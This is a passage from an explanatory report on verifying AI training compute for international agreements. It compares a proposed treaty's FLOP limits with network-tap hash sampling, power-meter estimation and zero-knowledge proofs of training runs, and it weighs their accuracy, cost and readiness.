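Baker and colleagues suggest having a country's own designated chips issue its licences while foreign inspectors monitor them. The inspectors would know which chips had permission to run but couldn't switch them off.

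Sharing the keys mainly protects the governments that hold them from one another. All five could agree on a rule that suited them, and other countries, companies and private citizens would have no vote. Dalrymple's original plan had a stronger safeguard. The chips would have permanently blocked certain kinds of rules, such as one that made them report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible for early versions. Developers would have to define the forbidden rules precisely enough for a chip to detect them, and get the code almost perfectly right the first time, since nobody could update it later.

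Counting computation doesn't require the chip to enforce anything. A chip that only signs records needs no licence to run, so nobody can shut it down by withholding one. Inspectors would still need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. A government could still fine a developer whose certificates were missing, but the developer could challenge the fine in court while its chips kept running.

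## Verification that does not rely on trusted chips

A chip that signs records of its own work could help an American regulator check an American company. It would help much less with a treaty between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Several researchers have therefore designed checks that should work even if neither country trusts the other's hardware.

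### Why inspecting the chips isn't enough

Even if both countries examine the chips, they may miss sabotage. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives an example. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing how it adds tiny amounts of other elements to the silicon. The sabotaged chip has no extra circuits and the same layout as a normal one, so inspectors would probably miss the change even with an electron microscope.

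Nuclear arms control researchers have faced the same problem: for three decades they have tried to build electronics that two rival countries could both trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

If one country built the monitoring device itself, the other would have reason to distrust it. In an American data centre, for example, the Americans would fear that a Chinese device was copying their models, and China would fear that an American device was sending false reports.

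### A treaty with a limit of 10^24

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would depend on solving this problem. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, and presented the proposal at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates the first version to November 2025 and describes the treaty's fifteen articles.

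The treaty would sort new training runs by their total computation.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

*An International Agreement* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training that starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times that limit. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training. People could keep using models that already exist. The full text of the paper describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

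To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. It would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists a register of chip locations as one of the measures in this proposal.

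Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training methods, although they accept that such bans are normally a bad idea.

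At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. They would check whether the chips were serving users or training a model, and whether approved runs used only permitted methods. They could also demand to inspect suspicious sites elsewhere. As a last resort, if inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This doesn't require trusting the chips, but it stops all useful work on them.

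Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail before efforts to monitor known ones. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located only 15% of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could do better. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce the ban, let alone the 16-chip limit.

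Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Committing to a record before the questions come

Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, wants to replace much of the manual inspection with a system that governments could add to existing data centres.

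1. A device called a network tap receives a copy of all the data entering or leaving a group of AI servers.
2. The tap calculates hashes of this data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the data, or enough information to reproduce it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into a sealed-off set of computers inside the data centre.
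4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared calculation and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. If the computers agree with each other, they release a short verdict, such as a list of the hashes they checked.

Because the verifier already holds the hashes, the developer can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked. The developer fails the check if it no longer has the data or if the data gives a different hash.

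The sealed-off set would contain at least three computers with different hardware and software. The developer's side would trust one, the verifier's side another and a third party the last. Neither country would have to trust the other's computer, because a false result would differ from the one its own computer produced.

Simple optical parts would let both sides see every message that leaves. A splitter can be just two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The developer would get a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends and could recalculate the hashes to check that no secrets were leaving with them.

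Repeating a large calculation requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side would therefore use a much simpler device to give an AI chip the inputs but not the developer's claimed answer. Even a chip that someone had tampered with would then have to do the calculation to produce a matching answer.

The repeated calculation also has to match to the last digit. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The developer would have to record the type of chip, the software version, how it divided the work and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya argues that these details would let another computer reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware.

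The sampling works like Shavit's chip inspections, except that the verifier samples pieces of work instead of chips. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If one in a million is false, it takes about 3 million checks to have the same chance. The method is therefore much better at detecting a large training run than a single forbidden conversation.

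Cankaya claims that checking a model's total training FLOP would be too coarse to catch covert development or deployment. The total can't show whether a developer has followed the rules he has in mind, which include allowing only approved models to run, banning uses such as fraud, and keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans. Two training runs can both total 5 × 10^23 FLOP even if one uses a forbidden method.

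He is right about such rules, and Scher and colleagues' treaty contains some of them. But enforcing the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP also requires knowing the total computation. A verifier could use records of individual jobs both to add up the computation and to examine what it was for.

Nobody has built the whole system. It should be easier to use for inference than for training, because a few hundred inference chips can form a closed group that exchanges mostly text with the outside. For training, either the group might have to include the entire cluster or the taps would have to keep up with the much faster links between servers. The verifier would also have to prevent data from bypassing the taps, for example as radio signals or through the power lines. Guards and cameras would still have to protect the equipment.

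Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a verification system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He wants them to be able to install it within weeks or months using parts that already exist. No test has yet shown that engineers can meet these goals.

### Reading the total from the power meter

An inspector can also estimate computation without seeing a developer's records. Chips use more electricity when they do more arithmetic, so the simplest estimate is:

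total computation ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s draws 15 megawatts, including cooling, for 29 days, or about 10.4 million kilowatt-hours in total. If tests show that similar equipment performs about 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, the site has performed about 10^25 FLOP. The number of FLOP per kilowatt-hour varies with the type of chip and how efficiently the developer uses it, so the inspector has to calibrate the estimate with known jobs.

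In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried this on a machine with two V100s, an old Nvidia chip. The researcher ran imitation training jobs in 88 configurations, varying features such as model size and text length, and recorded the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was and how much data passed between them. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

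| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Simple formula using all three signals | 15.1% |
| Simple formula using power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The best result, a median error of 10.4%, is well below the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers who can see their own logs, but half the errors were larger than 10.4%. The result also comes from two chips running short jobs, while a leading model may need tens of thousands of chips for months.

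The experiment still relied partly on the chips, because the readings came from Nvidia's own sensors and software. An inspector who distrusted Nvidia would need separate meters. With the simple formula, using power alone gave a smaller error than using all three signals, which suggests that ordinary electricity meters might be enough.

In tests of deliberate evasion, the worst estimate was 41% below the true total. At that error, a reported total of 10^25 FLOP could really be:

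10^25 ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

To be sure of noticing a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24, inspectors would have to investigate anything above about 5.9 × 10^23. Even that threshold may be too high, because 41% is only the worst error one researcher found on one machine, and a government with more time and better engineers might find a way to hide more.

A power reading also covers everything the chips did and doesn't identify the model. It is most useful for checking a developer's records. If the declared jobs account for only half of a site's electricity use, inspectors have good reason to ask about the rest.

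### Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a training run, the statement could be that a developer followed a certain procedure, with certain data and starting parameters, and used no more than 10^24 FLOP. The verifier would see hashes of the procedure, data and parameters, but not their contents. It could check the proof on its own computer, and the mathematics would make it practically impossible for the developer to prove a false statement, whatever chips it owned.

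The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving a $14 million run would cost $7 trillion. An existing system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The chip that made the proof could do the original calculation in less than a second.

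Earlier systems also proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had done, because they converted the model's decimal numbers into a form that suits the proof but rounds differently. A small difference may not matter for one answer, but it can grow over a long training run, where each step depends on the last.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) outlines a method that would not require proving every operation.

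1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting parameters, along with a limit such as 10^24 FLOP.
2. The auditor chooses some of the data at random. The developer trains on it for one step and proves that the step followed the declared procedure.
3. During the real run, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results from every step. Network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers.
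4. The auditor picks a step and some of its results at random. The developer repeats that step and proves that those results are correct and match the earlier hashes.
5. Each proof updates a running count of the FLOP used and shows that it is still below the declared limit.

If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random would have about a 10^−20 chance of missing the error. The final proof would be only about 200 kilobytes. An outsider could learn the model's rough size and number of layers, but not the rest of its design.

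Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that this would add only a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, and that a working version could be ready in about 36 months, which would be around mid-2029. Both claims are untested.

Their detailed estimate is 2–10% of the training cost, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run like Llama 3.1's. Most of it comes from making the chips add numbers in exactly the same order each time, which slows them down. They estimate this slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. That figure excludes a common way of dividing each layer among several chips, which would add to the cost until someone writes better software for it. The overall estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier factor of 500,000, because the earlier figure was for proving a whole run, while the new one leaves out the cost of making the sampled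 proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to be a fraction of a percent.

They list thirteen open problems, which fall into four areas.

| Area | What researchers still have to do |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Find a cheaper way to check large multiplications; make each small check cheaper; prove the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Make the slowest part of training repeatable at a cost below 5%; support different types of chips |
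| Independent evidence | Build an open network tap that is fast enough; match network traffic to the model's calculations; observe traffic inside a server; tell hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider use | Cover mixture-of-experts models; cover reinforcement learning; cover runs across several data centres; translate ordinary training code into the required description |

The backward pass is the greatest risk to this method. Nobody has proved one in zero knowledge even for a model with a million parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle in proving the backward pass would force them to rethink the whole method.

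The "wider use" problems are also serious because the blueprint covers only pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token, like Llama 3.1. It would not cover DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, or the reinforcement learning behind most reasoning models. A regulator in 2029 might therefore be able to verify only a kind of training that leading developers had largely abandoned.

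The method also needs independent evidence that the calculation took place on real machines, because a developer could otherwise publish hashes for an invented run. Network taps would supply this evidence. A network card that signs its own reports would be easier to install, but verifiers would then have to trust its manufacturer. A proof about one run does not cover other runs on the same chips, so inspectors would still need to account for all the computation at the site.

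### Choosing among the three

| | Repeating sampled work | Outside signals | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact for each sampled job, if the records are complete | 10.4% median error, and up to 41% too low under evasion | Exact for each sampled result, with a running limit on FLOP |
| Secrecy | Private data enters a sealed-off room, and only hashes and verdicts leave | Inspectors don't see code or data, though detailed power readings can reveal something about a model | The developer keeps the model's design, parameters and data |
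| Cost | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's price, ideally under 1% | Probably low, but no estimate exists for a large data centre | Estimated at 2–10% of training, plus the proofs |
| Readiness | Many parts exist, but not the whole system | Tested on two old chips | About 36 months, if researchers solve the open problems |

If a treaty had to start soon, power meters and on-site inspectors would be the most realistic choice, since neither requires a new invention. Sampled re-computation could then reduce the inspectors' work and catch violations that a meter can't detect. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", which would replace the sealed-off computers if the proofs become efficient enough. That order seems right, because a developer switching to proofs could keep the same hashed records and change only how it answers the verifier's questions.

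With any of these methods, a failed check could mean cheating or a fault. Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed because of a hardware error, inspectors would face several false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the treaty, but routinely excusing them would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. He therefore wants the two countries to measure the normal rate of faults before they begin, and to agree on how much more a developer must reveal after each kind of failure.
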